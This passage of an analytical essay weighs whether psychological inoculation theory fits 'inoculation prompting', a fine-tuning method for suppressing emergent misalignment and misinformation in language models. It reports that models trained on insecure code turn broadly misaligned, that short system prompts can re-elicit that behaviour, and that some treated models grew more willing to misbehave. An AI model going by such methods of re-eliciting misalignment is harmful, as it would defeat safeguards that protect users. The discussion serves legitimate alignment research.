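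In that comparison, the sentence reduced the harm done by flawed training data. The inoculation proposed in the commentary is meant to do more, by making a model handle misinformation better than it would have without the training. A developer who can leave false claims out of the training data needs evidence that adding them helps, and these experiments did not involve false claims.

Other results make the proposed prompt look harder to write. Models fine-tuned on insecure computer code often start to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training, but the models still wrote insecure code. In the medical case, a prompt that is too general might produce a model that is otherwise pleasant but still repeats the false health claims. The sentence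 about Spanish did suppress the exact behaviour it named, so a prompt that names health misinformation might do better.

Even when an inoculation prompt works, other prompts can still elicit the behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues could bring back emergent misalignment in the treated models with a short system prompt about writing code. Wichers and colleagues found that the method made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave on request. A hospital that controlled every prompt might accept this, but the risk is greater for a public chatbot, which anyone can prompt.

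Proponents of the comparison can point to the game *Bad News*, which looks much more like inoculation prompting than McGuire's essays do because players write fake news themselves. Columbia Journalism Review quotes van der Linden's advice that it is better to "play offense rather than defense", and asking a model to produce misinformation in a controlled setting fits that advice well. The activities are similar, but the tests differ. Players learn the names of techniques, and researchers then check whether they spot them in other people's posts, whereas experimenters check what the model writes itself.

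### Does a model forget its training?

In people, protection fades with time, so van der Linden (2023), in an excerpt from his book *Foolproof*, recommends "booster shots" and feedback. A model can lose a trained response only through further training, when adjustments for the new task undo those for the old one. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The nearest human equivalent to a model's forgetting during further training is interference, in which something learned later makes earlier material harder to recall. Interference causes some human forgetting, so the two processes may overlap. But psychologists measure fading in days, during which people sleep, talk to others and hear other news, and the researchers control none of this. For a model, the only relevant measure of time is the number of training steps, and the developer decides what goes into them.

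There is very little direct evidence on this. Kanaan and colleagues' control models, which were trained only on genuine notices, became more willing to carry out harmful requests. This suggests that ordinary training can erode a model's caution, although those models had not been inoculated. Wichers and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that inoculation prompting may be less effective at preventing unwanted behaviour when training continues for longer. They suspect that training eventually overrides the model's understanding of the added instruction, and that mixing in examples of ordinary instruction-following might help. Here the protection fails while the model is still learning from the harmful data, rather than working and then fading.

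Researchers could test directly whether a model's protection fades as a person's does by immunizing a model, training it further on harmless text and counting the falsehoods it rejects at intervals. If rejection fell quickly at first and then slowly, the curve would look like human forgetting, but many processes decline that way, so the similarity would not be enough to show a common cause. Researchers would learn more by checking whether a small booster restored the response faster than the original training had built it, and whether protection against new claims disappeared before protection against the old ones.

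### Other things called inoculation

Some researchers apply the word "inoculated" to the message instead of its reader. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of language models meant to protect readers from manipulation. One model lists the persuasion techniques it finds in an article. Another is given the article and the list, and is instructed to rewrite the text to correct the problems while keeping the information. The researchers call the result inoculated content.

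Volkova and colleagues cite McGuire and say that their system includes both awareness of threat and refutation in advance. But they prompt the model to return only the rewritten text, without explanations. Readers see an article without the fallacies and have no reason to know it contained any, so they get no warning, weakened attack or refutation. This is closer to reducing their exposure to fallacies than to building their resistance.

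Their measurements are also about texts. They estimate, for example, that an appeal to authority raises their measure of detection by 0.43 and that a red herring lowers it by 0.39. These figures may help an editor decide which articles to check by hand, but they don't measure whether anyone who reads the rewritten article will resist the original claim later. Cleaner articles could still be worth having, since a reader who never meets a misleading argument doesn't need to resist it. But McGuire thought truisms were so fragile because people had been sheltered in this way from arguments against them.

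*Inoculate Everything*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends inoculation prompting by proposing that all of a model's training text be preceded by a description of its context, such as a note that what follows is an untrusted document. The aim is for the model to learn what such documents contain without adopting their behaviour. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the inoculation prompting research took place, followed with *Don't Inoculate Everything*. The forum post's writer thinks the two mostly agree, since both call for reliable labels to guide what the model learns. In this use, "inoculation" means labelling data, which may involve no attack, belief or refutation.

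### How much do the missing ingredients matter?

A defender of the comparison can say that critics expect models to respond to threat when psychologists still disagree about whether threat produces resistance in people. Memory was the strongest predictor of lasting resistance in Maertens and colleagues' experiments. If most of the human effect comes from remembering a correction and recognising a similar attack, the absence of threat in a model is a minor difference.

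This is a good reply to the objection that models can't be inoculated because they can't feel threatened, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to use McGuire's theory to design training. If memory explains the effect in both people and models, the shared mechanism is learning from corrected examples, which teachers and engineers knew about without a theory of inoculation. The parts of the theory that go beyond this have the least support in people and the fewest tests in models.

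Similarly, learning to produce a correction from labelled examples might be a mechanical description of how a model gets inoculated, like a description of nerve cells for a person. One process can have both a psychological description and a mechanical one. But then the psychological description should predict something that the mechanical one doesn't, such as the extra protection from combining support with refutation.

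The other reply is that a useful analogy doesn't need a shared cause. McGuire's own work is the best example. He knew that resistance to arguments doesn't involve antibodies, but he still got from medicine the idea that a belief nobody attacks might be the weakest kind. He then tested the idea on people, and his results didn't depend on immunology. Raza and colleagues' experiment on doses is a more modest example. The vaccine comparison suggested asking how much false material to include, and the answer is useful even to a developer who has never heard of McGuire.

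Used this way, the vaccine analogy only has to suggest experiments, and some of its suggestions will be wrong. For example, a developer who took it literally would start inoculation prompting with the mildest request for bad behaviour that had any effect, but Wichers and colleagues' correlations suggest starting with the strongest request.
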